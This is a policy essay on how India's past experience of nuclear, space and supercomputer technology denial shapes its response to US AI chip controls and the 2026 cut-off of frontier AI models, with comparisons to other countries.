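India's votes on export controls show its change of position most clearly. In 1988 it put the role of science and technology in international security on the First Committee's agenda, and it used the resulting resolutions to attack the supplier groups. Introducing one of these resolutions in October 2001, the Indian diplomat Seetharam described "discriminatory control regimes" as groups of countries that traded technology among themselves "while denying access to others" (*Introduction of the Resolution “Role of Science and Technology”*, 2001). Seetharam wanted agreements that were open to every country and applied the same rules to all.

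The 2004 version expressed concern about "ad hoc and exclusive export control regimes" that held back developing countries. The committee approved it by 101 votes to 49, with 17 abstentions, according to the UN General Assembly's *Role of science and technology in the context of international security* (2004). The vote divided countries roughly into buyers and suppliers of technology. China voted in favour and Pakistan co-sponsored the text, while the United States, Britain, France and Germany voted against.

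India joined three of the supplier groups between 2016 and 2018. At the General Assembly's 2017 session, it brought back a "revamped" resolution, according to *Statement by Ambassador (Dr.) Pankaj Sharma* (Sharma, 2019). The new version dealt with how to follow and discuss emerging technologies, and the committee adopted it by consensus. By 2024, India's draft, *Role of science and technology in the context of international security* (UN General Assembly, 2024), had 17 co-sponsors. Nine of them, including Australia, Germany and Israel, had voted against the 2004 text.

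China took up the cause that India had dropped. In 2021 it began sponsoring a resolution on the peaceful uses of technology, which it presents as defending every country's right to use science for peaceful purposes, according to the Chinese foreign ministry's *Working Paper on UNGA Resolution “Promoting International Cooperation on Peaceful Uses* (2024). A UN General Assembly report lists Russia and Pakistan among the sponsors in 2024.

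India abstained on the resolution in both 2022 and 2024, for reasons that a long-standing member of the supplier groups might have given. Its diplomats said that non-proliferation agreements require countries to regulate such trade and that the resolution's sponsors had export controls of their own. In *India’s Explanation of Vote (POST VOTING) Other Disarmament Measures Cluster* (2022), the Permanent Mission of India to the UN said that "undue tinkering" with the balance might be "fraught with risks". In another statement that autumn, the Permanent Mission of India to the UN (2022) called for transfers of dual-use technology to be "effectively regulated".

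Rivalry with China and Pakistan probably also made the resolution unattractive to India. But it cannot explain the whole change, because India rewrote its own text four years before China introduced a competing one. Membership, or the prospect of it, fits the dates better. India now even cites its membership when declining to join the Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates sales of conventional weapons. When it abstained on resolutions supporting the treaty in 2024 and 2025, it cited its place in the Wassenaar Arrangement as proof of good conduct.

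India has not entirely given up its older position. It still supports technology transfer and "universal, non-discriminatory and verifiable nuclear disarmament", according to the Government of India's *Follow-up to the 2013 high-level meeting of the General Assembly*, and it abstained on China's resolution rather than voting against it. But supporting the resolution in 2024, two years after the United States began restricting AI chips, would have been an easy way to object to export controls. The abstention suggests that India no longer sees them mainly as an injustice.

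### Does India shape the rules?

Several writers see an opening for India. *India's World*, a foreign affairs magazine, argues that the debate over AI rules is split between countries that care mostly about safety and countries that want state control, and that India could lead a third group by linking trust with development. Xavier says India was mostly defensive in past trade and climate talks but is now seeking a leading role on technology.

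India has had some success in deciding where governments negotiate on AI and in keeping unwelcome obligations out of the results. It has chaired or co-chaired three of the main efforts on AI, and it persuaded the United States and China to endorse the same declaration. The sponsors of the autonomous weapons resolution changed their text to win India's vote.

India has been much less successful in getting obligations that would help it. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) described the summit as "big on investment, thinner on binding commitments". According to Fortune, many had hoped the summit would give middle powers a way to share in benefits now concentrated in American and Chinese companies, and some left with mixed feelings. The June cut-off is stronger evidence of the lack of useful obligations, because it came less than four months after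 the United States endorsed the declaration and did not violate any part of it.

India could hardly have won a binding promise from Washington, whoever hosted the summit. Xavier sees no realistic prospect of a global AI treaty and writes that today "there are no rooms to join". Even a draft affirming the UN's role in bringing countries together to discuss civilian AI was contested in November 2026, when a General Assembly committee approved it by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). Russia introduced the draft, and the United States and the EU objected to it.

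India is also partly responsible for the lack of forums where it could help write AI rules. Xavier calls India a reluctant participant in UN-led efforts to govern technology, and at times an active opponent. In talks on cybercrime and the internet, it has sometimes sided with China and Russia. Xavier expects India to form small groups of countries to work on AI instead, as it did for solar energy. It has already joined one such group, the US-led Pax Silica, where it brought up the June cut-off.

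## What lessons do Indians draw for AI, and does the record support them?

India's diplomats now defend export controls at the UN, but other Indians still treat the years of technology denial as a guide to what India should do next. After Washington cut off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, company founders, investors and columnists argued over which lesson to draw. Some wanted India to build its own models. Others wanted closer ties with Washington, a wider circle of partners, or better use of India's customers and engineers. Many of them cited the same few events.

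### The case for building at home

Sridhar Vembu, co-founder of the Indian software company Zoho, responded to the cut-off within a day. He called technology the "ultimate weapon", declared globalisation dead and asked, "Why pay money to people who don't even want to sell to you?", according to IANS's *US AI export restrictions show technology is ultimate weapon* (2026). A day later Pratyush Kumar, who runs Sarvam, a Bengaluru company that trains Indian models, warned AI users not to "confuse access with ownership". According to Business Today, Kumar said a company is vulnerable if someone outside it controls the technology that sets it apart. Both men have a commercial interest in this argument because they sell alternatives to American software, but the cut-off had just shown that the vulnerability was real.

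The claim that denial helps its target is older. In *US tech curbs and China's AI success hold lessons for us*, a column for the business newspaper Mint, Matthan (2025) argued that denial often spurs self-reliance and that India must develop its own technology too. His opening example was the American ban on the video app TikTok, which sent more than 700,000 users to another Chinese app in two days. But those users could download a substitute immediately, while a country that cannot buy a reactor seldom has a substitute so readily available.

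The claim also has a theory behind it, which the political scientist Mark Zachary Taylor calls "creative insecurity". It holds that governments give science and technology high priority when they face threats from abroad. Firstpost applied the idea to DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose cheap and capable model surprised the industry in January 2025.

Those who want an Indian frontier model usually cite Indian precedents. A column carried by IMPRI, an Indian research institute, argued that private companies lack the ambition, so the government must take the lead as it did in atomic energy, space and computing. It cited C-DAC, which built the PARAM supercomputer in three years on a small budget. The Financial Express's *Time for India to Break Out of AI Slumber* also cited the 1998 nuclear tests as a triumph of Indian research under sanctions. But the 1998 sanctions came after the tests, so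 only the older controls could have affected that research.

Mohandas Pai, an investor and former finance chief of the software company Infosys, made the boldest proposal. He called for a sovereign AI fund of 500 billion rupees (about $5 billion) a year and another 2 trillion rupees in credit guarantees, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s model shutdown just handed India’s sovereign AI movement its strongest argument*. The fund alone would spend about 24 times as much each year as the IndiaAI Mission, which has a five-year budget of 103.7 billion rupees.

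Vembu does not want India to enter that race. Business Today's *'Ultimate weapon...'* (2026) reports that he said joining it would cost well over $100 billion, and that he recommended smaller models, including open ones from India and China, and cheaper lines of research. So "self-reliance" covers two different plans, and evidence for one may not support the other.

### Goswami's two grids

Arindam Goswami's study for the Takshashila Institution is the most systematic attempt to draw lessons from the Indian cases. Goswami asks when denial works, first from the supplier's side and then from the target's. On the supplier's side, the study combines control of the supply chain with cooperation among suppliers.

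| | Suppliers cooperate closely | Suppliers cooperate little |
|---|---|---|
| **They control most of the supply chain** | "Iron Gate": nuclear technology | "Fragile Bloc": supercomputers |
| **They control little of it** | "Paper Wall": biological materials | "Hollow Threat": encryption in the 1990s |

Controls on encryption failed most clearly. The United States treated strong encryption as a munition and tried to limit its export, but encryption is mathematics, and any competent programmer could write it. The second grid combines the target's research ability with its access to other partners.

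| | Many other partners | Few other partners |
|---|---|---|
| **Strong research at home** | "Resilient Transformer": India in space | "Determined Innovator": India in nuclear technology |
| **Weak research at home** | "Dependent Opportunist": Pakistan's nuclear and missile programmes | "Vulnerable Dependent": North Korea in advanced chips |

Goswami then pairs a box from each grid to predict how a contest will go. He expects American chip controls to hold China back for three to five years, and China to make chips good enough for most civilian and military uses by 2030. He thinks controls on AI itself will work even less well, and calls them more "Paper Wall" than "Iron Gate", because algorithms and software spread easily. The weights of LLaMA, a model made by the American company Meta, became public in 2023.

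The grids are useful for sorting cases but less useful for prediction. Goswami judges a country's research ability partly by what it eventually built, so the countries he rates as able will tend to be those that overcame denial. Some of the placements are also doubtful. He counts Russia among the partners that helped India's space programme, although it withdrew the engine technology under American pressure. He also classes India as having few nuclear partners, but France, China and Russia all sent fuel to Tarapur.

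Events cast doubt on the forecast for AI within four months. Indian users had only hosted access to Fable 5, and Washington ended it without help from any ally. Goswami acknowledges that a country controlling almost a whole supply chain may not need allies, and hosted access belongs in the top row of his first grid. His forecast was more accurate about the models' capabilities, since Anthropic reported that weaker models, one of them Chinese, could find the same software flaws. A government can therefore cut off one product completely without stopping the capability from spreading.

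Most of the forecast concerns China, which has leading laboratories and a chip industry of its own. *Shaastra*, a magazine published by the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, says that India, unlike the United States and China, lacks the ecosystem to be a frontier player in AI. If that is right, India's place on the second grid is nearer to Pakistan's in nuclear technology than to India's own in space. Controls could still work against India even if some technology gets through to China.

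### After denial, or because of it?

India built reactors, a cryogenic engine and parallel computers after other countries refused to share theirs, so denial did not stop it. Showing that denial made India stronger would require comparing it with an India that had kept its access. No such India exists, but South Korea and China offer a rough substitute.

In *Bhabha, Cold War, nuclear technology, 1955*, a column for the Indian Express, Raja Mohan (2026) writes that China and South Korea entered civilian nuclear power much later than India, yet built competitive industries that now dominate reactor exports to developing countries. "Dominate" is too strong, because Russia exports more reactors than either, but the difference from India is very large.

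South Korea's first power reactor, built by the American company Westinghouse, began commercial operation in 1978, nine years after India's Tarapur plant. In 1987 Korean companies signed a contract to learn reactor design from another American firm, Combustion Engineering. In 2009 South Korea won an order for four reactors in the United Arab Emirates. In 2021 it had about 23,000 megawatts of nuclear capacity, more than three times India's 6,780. China, which did not connect its first power reactor until 1991, had about 50,000.

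South Korea accepted limits on its nuclear program in return for that access. It joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1975, opened all its nuclear facilities to inspectors, and for decades neither enriched uranium nor reprocessed used fuel commercially. India has the full fuel cycle and nuclear weapons. South Korea's record is clearly better for a government that mainly wanted electricity, though one that mainly wanted freedom from foreign conditions might still prefer India's.

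China had tested a bomb before the Non-Proliferation Treaty's cut-off date, so it could import French reactors without opening its weapons plants to inspection. It also had far more money to spend than India, and India's programme was already missing its targets before 1974, so access to foreign technology cannot explain the whole gap between them. But the comparison does not support the idea that India gained from being denied that technology.

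India's own successes support the same conclusion, because most of them began with foreign help. Its standard reactor descends from a Canadian design, and the PARAM supercomputer ran on British chips. In the 1970s France shared the design of its Viking rocket engine with ISRO, and an Indian version has flown on the agency's rockets since the 1990s. The cryogenic engine is a good comparison because the same agency developed it. ISRO failed to get the Russian know-how for that engine and did not fly its own version successfully until 2014.

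Some evidence supports the self-reliance lesson. ISRO closed its first cryogenics team and turned down a cheap French offer, and the government approved substantial funding for an Indian engine only after Russia withdrew the technology. C. K. Raju's 1996 warning that laboratories with Cray supercomputers would neglect their own designs is also consistent with the lesson. Taylor's theory predicts this pattern, in which pressure from abroad makes a government fund work it had put off. But giving work a higher priority does not ensure a better result, and even Goswami, who believes denial ultimately strengthened India, writes of "huge costs and delays that outside help could’ve shaved off".

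These accounts seldom mention failures, and counting only the successes exaggerates what denial can teach. In the 1980s India began work on a jet engine, the Kaveri, for its own fighter. In 2008 it gave up on using the Kaveri in that aircraft, which still flies on American engines. Supercomputing, which the IMPRI column presents as a model, is a milder case. India has installed 37 machines under a national mission that began in 2015, with about half their content made in India and a combined speed of about 40 petaflops (a petaflop is a thousand trillion calculations a second). El Capitan, the American machine that topped the world ranking in 2025, exceeds 1,700 petaflops. Goswami says that India "still has a long way to go".

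### Did India isolate itself?

Raja Mohan, a foreign policy scholar and contributing editor of the Indian Express, draws almost the opposite lesson from the nuclear years. The physicist Homi Bhabha, who founded India's nuclear programme, presided over the first UN conference on peaceful atomic energy in 1955. His ties with Western scientists brought help from the United States, Canada, Britain and France. Raja Mohan argues that India misread the politics of nuclear technology after Bhabha and Prime Minister Jawaharlal Nehru died in the mid-1960s. By the mid-1970s India was isolated, and its programme stagnated.

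He had made the point more sharply in December 2023 in another Indian Express column, *Why India cannot afford to repeat its nuclear weapons mistakes with AI*, which the exam-coaching site PWOnlyIAS summarised that month. There he blamed India's policy of campaigning for disarmament while keeping the weapons option open, and warned against looking for a special Indian "third way" in technology. He advises India to build AI capacity at home and deepen partnerships, above all with the United States, without ruling out others.

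Much of the record supports him. American and Canadian officials had told India how they interpreted their contracts, and India tested a nuclear device anyway. The 2008 waiver, which reopened the uranium trade, came from India's deliberate decision to seek closer ties with Washington and would probably not have happened otherwise.

But "posturing" makes India's choice sound easier than it was. To avoid isolation, India would have had to give up the bomb while it bordered a nuclear-armed China and had no ally bound to defend it. South Korea, which fits Raja Mohan's advice best, had American troops stationed there. China was an adversary of the United States when it tested, and it later gained access to nuclear trade largely because of the date of that test.

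Closeness to Washington has also protected India unevenly. It helped India escape rules aimed at it, including the suppliers' condition of 1992 and most of the Entity List, but helped much less when Washington had other concerns. The AI Diffusion Rule, designed with China in mind, put India in the middle tier alongside Poland, a NATO ally. The June order, which followed a fault in Anthropic's safeguards, shut out British users as well as Indian ones. Closer ties would not have exempted India from either measure, though they might help it regain access sooner.

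### More partners

Lokendra Sharma and Ashwin Prasad think Washington's behaviour has already ruled it out as India's sole partner (*In the face of Washington's tech shenanigans, New Delhi should choose collaboration*). Writing after the Trump administration had dropped the Diffusion Rule, they expected similar controls to return in another form. Yet they reject complete self-sufficiency, and read the history of denial as a reason for India to collaborate more widely and build basic strengths "while it still can".

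A commentary in ThePrint compares AI with oil and foreign-exchange reserves, which India already spreads across several sources, and proposes a coalition of countries with alternatives they can put into use. Sharma and Kotasthane, in *Towards techno-strategic autonomy*, want India to lead an "Open Technology Maitri" (friendship) that would help developing countries adopt technology anyone may use and modify. The Takshashila Institution's *Pathways to AI Sovereignty for India* names the European Union, Japan and Australia as partners. It defines sovereignty as the ability to act independently, which does not require a country to make everything itself.

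Past experience supports this lesson only if other suppliers are free to disagree with Washington. France could fuel Tarapur in 1983 because the two governments had agreed on it and the suppliers' rules still allowed it. Russia could send fuel in 2001 because it was willing to go against most of the Nuclear Suppliers Group. But Russia gave way over the rocket engines when the United States put substantial money at stake, and Japan had joined the American policy on supercomputers from the start.

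For AI chips the condition mostly fails, because American controls also apply to foreign factories that use American technology. China is the main supplier outside that system, and India has its own reasons to be cautious about relying on it. Takshashila Institution's *Should the US Sell Advanced GPUs to China?* (2026) says that India does not want China to dominate every layer of AI. It adds that the American debate over chip sales affects countries like India, which have no say in it.

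Models are easier to diversify, because India can keep a copy of an open one. A company that could move its work between an American service, an Indian model and a downloaded Chinese one would have lost much less in June than one that had built everything on Fable 5. But keeping substitutes ready costs money, and most customers will not pay for them until after a cut-off.

### Customers and engineers

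A fourth group thinks India has more bargaining power than it uses. In *The fable lesson*, a column for the Pioneer newspaper, Yadav (2026) argues that an Indian frontier model would be the wrong response to the cut-off, because India lacks both the computing power and the chip industry. He sees India's market as its strength and argues that it should bargain, because AI companies need India. Only the United States and China have more AI users and developers, and only one country contributes more to AI projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code.

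Yadav also cites a survey finding that 41 per cent of Indian workers use AI almost every day, compared with 26 per cent in China and 19 per cent in the United States. The survey almost certainly describes office workers, since so many Indians work on farms. The more Indians rely on a foreign service, the more its owner stands to lose by withdrawing it, but the harder it becomes for New Delhi to threaten to do without it.

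The size of India's market did not help it much in June 2026, which was a fair test. India was Anthropic's second-largest market. On 11 June, the day before the order, Tata Consultancy Services, one of India's biggest employers of software engineers, had announced that it would train 50,000 staff on Claude. Writing in the Economic Times ten days after the order, Kapoor and Zutshi concluded that being a customer is not the same as having control, because Anthropic has to obey the American government.

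India's market of a billion internet users had not won it early access to Claude Mythos Preview either. Bhandari (2026), in *Build, Not Buy*, an essay for Carnegie India, notes that 39 of the roughly 40 organisations in the first group were American. The exception was Britain's AI Safety Institute. Bhandari thinks expertise in testing and securing models might have earned India a place, but India had not yet built up that expertise.

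Commercial interest has helped India at other times. Congress eased the 1998 sanctions for the sake of American wheat farmers, and India offered the prospect of reactor orders during the nuclear negotiations. In both cases American sellers had time to lobby. Such leverage can help reopen a market after weeks or years, but it did not prevent a sudden order from an official worried about security.

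India's engineers may be a more reliable asset. Sahdev counts more than two million Indian professionals with AI skills, and Japan's offer of supercomputer time in return for help from Indian engineers suggests that India can trade their skills for computing power. Hindustan Times' *Navigating an era of tech disruption* (2026), an editorial of 5 December, advises India to become a dependable supplier in its areas of strength and to partner with trusted countries at the frontier. But AI may reduce demand for these engineers. In June the American property company Opendoor closed its Indian office, which had about 250 employees, and its chief executive cited the company's AI-based teams as the reason.

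### Something the world cannot do without

Bhandari wants India to find its leverage in hardware. He criticises Indian policymakers for assuming that the country will always be able to buy computing power abroad, run models trained elsewhere and add Indian applications on top. He found that most of the government's recent white papers on AI discuss computing power only as something to procure. Even a public scheme to share chips cheaply still depends on the price of importing them, and he likens it to subsidising a bus service on an expensive toll road.

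Bhandari's model is ASML, a Dutch company that makes the machines that print circuits onto chips. In the 1990s it was a distant third behind Nikon and Canon of Japan. It designed lenses with the German company Zeiss, led a European research group on extreme ultraviolet light from 1998 and later won the support of Intel, which did not want to rely on one supplier. ASML is now the only maker of extreme ultraviolet machines. He suggests that India copy only the company's choice of a hard problem that others needed solved.

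He proposes that India take up advanced packaging, which means stacking chips so that data travels a shorter distance between processor and memory. The interposer, the component that connects the stacked chips, needs only 65-nanometre manufacturing, a fairly old process that he thinks India could easily establish. Most American export controls apply to other parts of the industry, such as leading-edge machines, design software and finished AI chips, so India could enter this business without American approval.

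This is more practical than trying to build an Indian Nvidia, and it does not depend on the myth that being denied technology helps a country. ASML succeeded through partnerships, and so far India's chip programme has too. The American company Micron is about to start commercial production at a plant in Gujarat, and the Tata group is building a factory with Taiwan's PSMC. Bhandari praises the programme for having "delivered". That is generous, because in July 2026 the plants were still approaching full production and the agreement with ASML was only a memorandum of understanding.

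Being indispensable does not make a country independent. The Netherlands has gained influence through ASML, but it cannot use that influence freely, and its government restricts the company's exports to China in coordination with Washington. Such positions can also weaken over time. According to Goswami, after China cut rare-earth exports to Japan in 2010, Japan reduced its dependence within five years by recycling and using other materials. India would first have to reach the top tier in packaging, and would then have some years to use the advantage.

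### Is an AI model like a rocket engine?

All these lessons assume that AI resembles the technologies India was denied before. Kapoor and Zutshi doubt this because, they write, nuclear technology depended on physical capabilities and reached fixed thresholds, while the AI frontier keeps moving.

The cryogenic engine shows the difference. It had to put a two-tonne satellite into a particular orbit. India met that target about 18 years behind its first schedule, but the engine was still useful because satellites still needed to reach that orbit. An AI model that did not match Fable 5 until 2044 would be obsolete.

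How much it matters that an Indian model lags behind the best depends on the task. A bank that wants a voice assistant in Tamil needs one that understands its customers. If an Indian model can do that, it makes little difference that a better one exists in California, and for such work AI is rather like the rocket engine. Cyber defence is different, because the bank has to find its software flaws before an attacker does, and the attacker may have the newest model. India wanted Mythos so badly for this reason, and an Indian model two years behind would help least with this kind of work.

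The two technologies also differ in cost. The government approved about $108 million for the cryogenic stage in 1994 and $10 million for C-DAC's first supercomputer. Vembu's estimate for joining the AI frontier is hundreds of times the cryogenic sum, even after inflation. Pai's fund would need 20 years to reach $100 billion, and no government body has adopted the proposal. ANI's *US Warns on AI Sovereignty Costs, Hails India as Key Tech Ally* (2026) reports that Jacob Helberg, the American official who runs Pax Silica, warned governments in June against spending heavily to copy technology that already exists. Helberg's job is to promote the American alternative, but Vembu's figures support the same advice on frontier models.

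The open models Sarvam released at the New Delhi summit in February 2026 give an idea of what India can do now. They have 30 billion and 105 billion parameters (the numbers that make up a model's weights), and Kumar says the larger is the first sovereign Indian model built from scratch. At 16 bits per parameter, the larger model's weights take up about 210 gigabytes, so it fits on a single server with eight H100s. An Indian hospital or ministry could run it on its own premises, where no foreign government could switch it off.

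It is still far from the frontier. The Next Web judged in June that neither Sarvam nor Krutrim, another Indian AI company, was close to Fable 5. Krutrim had by then turned from building foundation models to renting out computing infrastructure. Sarvam has trained its models on about 3,400 H100s. If all of those ran without a break at 40 per cent of their top speed on 16-bit numbers, the time they would need to reach the Diffusion Rule's threshold of 10²⁶ operations would be:

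10²⁶ ÷ (3,400 × 4 × 10¹⁴ per second) ≈ 7.4 × 10⁷ seconds, or about 850 days

The IndiaAI Mission's 38,000 GPUs could do it in about 11 weeks if they were all H100s in one data centre and free of other work. They are a mix of chips, spread among several companies and in use on other projects. Their dispersal is therefore as much an obstacle to training a fairly large Indian model as their number. That threshold dates from January 2025, however, and the leading developers have since gone beyond it. Kumar plans models with around a trillion parameters and tens of megawatts of computing capacity in India by 2027.

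India is short of more than money and chips. Hemant Mohapatra, a partner at the investment firm Lightspeed, argued that talent and access to computing matter more than capital. Kapoor and Zutshi want the conditions for "ten Sarvams", since a single promising laboratory may fail and strong ones tend to produce others, as OpenAI produced Anthropic. They point to Singapore, which built research institutes and recruited foreign scientists before it had a biotechnology industry, an effort that took decades. They doubt that India's big software-service companies can build such laboratories, because they spend little on research.

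Every Indian model also runs on imported hardware. Once ISRO had mastered its engine, it could keep building more, but Sarvam's next model will need chips from Nvidia. Business Today's *India’s AI dream runs on a stack it does not control* (2026) lists foreign software frameworks and platforms as further dependencies. In this respect AI is closer to the PARAM supercomputer, which India designed but for which it bought the processors. Supercomputers also kept advancing, as AI does, and Cray could not resell the ageing machine it had built for Bangalore. India built useful supercomputers that never caught up with the fastest, and that record is probably the best guide in its own history to what a national AI programme might achieve.

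Open-weight models have no close precedent in the earlier episodes, when nobody published complete plans for a cryogenic engine that any country could copy. By late 2026 the strongest open-weight models were Chinese and only months behind the best American ones, so an Indian company could download something far more capable than India could yet train. This favours Vembu's cheaper version of self-reliance over Pai's. *Why India Needs AI Sovereignty* (Srinivasan, 2026) argues that India need not win the model race but must be a country that nobody can switch off, a test that a downloaded model passes.

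The copy would become outdated, however, and its Chinese developer could decide not to publish the next one. Engineers would also have to check the copy for hidden faults before using it in a bank or a power grid, and they could do that much better if they had trained large models themselves. Gaining that experience is a better reason to fund companies like Sarvam than the hope of matching Fable 5, and it would apply even if no foreign government had ever refused India technology.

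## How much of New Delhi's response does the history explain?

The history probably explains less than newspaper columns and think-tank papers suggest. Writers arguing about AI often cite the fuel for Tarapur or the Russian rocket engines, but Indian officials seldom do so when they deal with Washington. Several countries with very different histories also reacted to the June 2026 cut-off in much the same way as India.

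Two other explanations compete with the memory of technology denial. India depends on foreign chips and models today, regardless of what happened in 1974. Its leaders also believe that it should rank among the leading powers, so they may resent being placed in a lower tier even when it does them little harm. These three explanations predict different things, but all can be true at once, and an old cut-off may make a new dependence feel more dangerous.

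| | Memory of denial | Present dependence | Claim to rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| What officials cite | Past refusals and sanctions | Cost, supply and the risk of disruption | India's size, talent and leadership |
| Reaction compared with other restricted countries | Stronger | Similar, if they are equally dependent | Strongest where India is placed below its peers |
| US-led technology groups | Keep a distance | Join if this secures supply | Join if India gets a proper place |
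| American controls on China | Object on principle | Judge them by India's own interests | Object if China gets better terms |

### Who brings up the past?

Members of parliament have asked the government directly about American chip controls, so its written answers are a reasonable test of the history's influence. In March 2025, two months after the US issued the AI Diffusion Rule, two MPs asked whether the government had assessed the rule's effect on India's access to GPUs and on their cost. The IT ministry (MeitY) replied in Hindi with *एआई चिपों पर अमरीकी निर्यात प्रतिबंधों का प्रभाव* (2025), which covers GPU rental at an average of 115 rupees an hour, subsidies for chip factories and India's role in international AI meetings. The ministry did not say whether anyone had made an assessment, and it did not mention nuclear, rocket or supercomputer denial.

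That July the opposition MP Asaduddin Owaisi gave the government an opening to complain when he asked whether India had approached the United States about reclassification or an exemption from the rule. MeitY's *कृत्रिम बुद्धिमत्ता हार्डवेयर निर्यात पर अमेरिकी निबंधनों का प्रभाव* (2025) notes that Washington had dropped the rule in May, then turns to India's high place in international AI rankings and its aim of becoming a global leader. It does not answer the question about an exemption. The reply is mostly about India's standing, and again does not mention past denial.

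Indian officials speak openly about past sanctions and technology denial, presenting the country's nuclear tests and rocket programme as examples of national resolve. In May 2026, a month before the cut-off, Prime Minister Modi called the 1998 nuclear tests a "landmark moment" for Indian science, according to ThePrint's *Modi recalls 1998 Pokhran tests on National Technology Day* (2026). In an older speech, quoted in narendramodi.in's *Pokhran tests demonstrated India's might to the world*, he praised Prime Minister Vajpayee for testing again after other countries had imposed sanctions. President Clinton in fact imposed the American sanctions on the day of the second round. In December 2026, ISRO's chairman, V. Narayanan, who is not the scientist arrested in 1994, described India's progress in cryogenics since foreign countries refused it the technology, according to IANS's *India advanced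 in cryogenic tech despite denial by foreign nations* (2026).

When discussing AI, ministers have tended to make other comparisons. Two weeks after the cut-off, Jitendra Singh, the science minister, grouped AI with nuclear, space and quantum technology. Suppliers had once denied India nuclear and space technology, but he presented all four as fields that would decide future growth and in which India was rising, according to *AI, Nuclear, Space, Quantum Key to India’s Future Growth* (2026). S. Jaishankar, the foreign minister, linked AI to nuclear power in April 2025 because of the renewed interest in nuclear energy, according to Business Today's *S. Jaishankar* (2025). The following January, he gave 5G, the mobile network standard, as his example of a strategic vulnerability, according to Business Today's *From Long Wars To 5G Risks* (2026).

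Other politicians have cited India's standing or supply problems. The day after the June order, Tejasvi Surya, a ruling-party MP, said that a country of India's "civilisational weight" had no alternative to sovereign AI, according to Prokerala's *US AI curbs show need for India's sovereign AI* (2026). The defence minister, Rajnath Singh, said in November that India should seek global leadership in critical technologies, according to Hindustan Times' *India should seek global leadership in critical technologies to meet future challenges* (2026). Raghav Chadha, then speaking in the upper house for the opposition Aam Aadmi Party, complained about the price of GPUs and problems in the global supply chain, according to Free Press Journal's *GPU Shortage Could Choke Data Centre Expansion*.

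The nuclear, rocket and computing cases appear much more often outside government, in the columns by Matthan and others and above all in Goswami's study. Founders use them less. Sarvam's Pratyush Kumar based his argument on the difference between access and ownership. His co-founder Vivek Raghavan had warned of "technological colonisation", according to Business Today's *Why India's dependence on foreign AI is raising sovereignty concerns* (2026). That phrase recalls British rule more than Tarapur. Sahdev compared India to a tenant whose landlord can change the locks.

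Officials' silence about past technology denial is weak evidence of what they think. A civil servant who wants access to an American model has good reason not to start with old complaints, and ministries write parliamentary answers to reveal as little as possible. Past denial may also still affect policy through institutions that outlast the memory of it. C-DAC still develops PARAM supercomputers, and the government told the Rajya Sabha (2025) that making such technology at home would reduce dependence on imports. But the prime minister enjoys telling the Pokhran story and could easily use it to defend Indian AI to an Indian audience. Ministers may have compared AI export controls to past denial somewhere, but the comparison does not seem to be a regular part of the government's case.

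### Countries with a different past

Canada cut off India's reactor supplies after the 1974 test, yet in June 2026 its prime minister, Mark Carney, drew almost the same lesson from the Anthropic order as Indian officials did. He blamed "over-reliance on certain models" and said that countries would be at fault if they did not now build more of their own and diversify, according to Bloomberg's *Carney Says Anthropic Ban Shows Risk of Relying on Big AI Models* (2026).

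European politicians were at least as alarmed. Nolan (2026) collected their reactions in *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble*. Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, compared AI to electricity and said that others can unplug infrastructure they control. Aura Salla, a Finnish member of the European Parliament, warned against building on access that a foreign government could switch off overnight. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member, wanted the EU to pool computing power with countries such as Canada and Singapore. Nine days before the order, the European Commission had published a plan for "technological sovereignty" that targeted 422 billion euros of investment over a decade.

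The United States had denied technology to some of these countries before. Britain lost access to American nuclear secrets in 1946, after helping to develop the first atomic bomb. In the 1960s Washington held back powerful computers from France's nuclear weapons programme, and France responded with a state plan for its own computer industry. But the politicians Nolan quotes were reacting to the order itself, and Europeans had more recent reasons for distrust, including American tariffs and President Trump's demand for Greenland. The call for sovereign AI therefore did not require a history like India's.

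India's reaction to the AI Diffusion Rule fits the memory explanation even less well. The rule put 17 EU members, including Poland, in the same middle tier as India. On the day Washington announced it, the European commissioners Henna Virkkunen and Maroš Šefčovič publicly expressed concern and argued that it was in America's own interest to sell chips to the whole EU without limits. New Delhi's first response came from unnamed officials, who said only, "We are evaluating the impact", according to The Week's *India evaluating impact of proposed US restriction on AI chip export* (2025). If memory of denial had driven the response, India should have protested more loudly than Europe.

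The difference had other causes. The rule split the EU's single market, which gave Brussels a special grievance, while India's purchases fitted under the rule's cap. Washington also took three Indian nuclear bodies off the Entity List that week, so it was a poor moment for New Delhi to complain. Poland is also an imperfect comparison, because Western governments denied it advanced technology when it was in the Soviet bloc.

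Gulf states bargained for chips instead. According to Bhandari, the Trump administration agreed to supply them with AI hardware and received promises of very large investments. Malaysia helped Washington with enforcement. From 14 July 2025, it required companies to declare planned exports and transfers of advanced AI chips, even those not on its control list, according to Bernama. India has acted similarly, offering to buy more American goods, joining an American-led group and asking for better terms.

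### Shocks closer to the present

The closest Indian precedent for June 2026 may be Microsoft's suspension of services, including email, to the Indian oil refiner Nayara Energy in July 2025. Microsoft acted after the EU imposed sanctions on Nayara, which is just under half owned by Russia's state oil firm, Rosneft. Nayara went to court in Delhi, and Microsoft restored the services within days. As with Fable 5, but unlike in the nuclear sanctions or the rocket dispute, a foreign company switched off a hosted service in India because of a decision that India had no part in.

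India has also learned the risks of dependence from its dealings with China. Chhabra (2026), a former White House official, listed several examples in testimony to an American commission on China. After Indian and Chinese soldiers fought in the Galwan valley in 2020, China delayed German tunnel-boring machines bound for Indian projects. From 2023 it controlled exports of gallium and germanium, which chipmakers need. In 2025 it restricted the movement of equipment and specialists for making the newest iPhones, and hundreds of Chinese engineers left Indian factories run by Foxconn, which assembles phones for Apple. In April that year it also began requiring licences for rare-earth magnets, which caused delays of 45 days.

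The Indian government spoke more openly about the magnets than about American chips. Owaisi asked about the chip rule in July 2025 and about China's curbs on magnet exports in August. Jitin Prasada, the junior minister who answered both questions, told parliament that the Chinese curbs were hurting Indian industry, including makers of electric vehicles, according to Lokmat Times' *China's magnet export curbs impacting Indian industries, says government* (2025). Prasada had a real shortage to report in August, whereas Washington had dropped the chip rule before it took effect. This suggests that officials care more about present harm than about who causes it.

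All these events came before November 2025, when a government committee listed geopolitical instability among the risks of AI. They could have made its members worry about foreign supply even if no one remembered the supercomputer disputes of the 1980s. But the two explanations are hard to separate, since someone who remembered those disputes would probably take Nayara's case more seriously.

### What resentment would not predict

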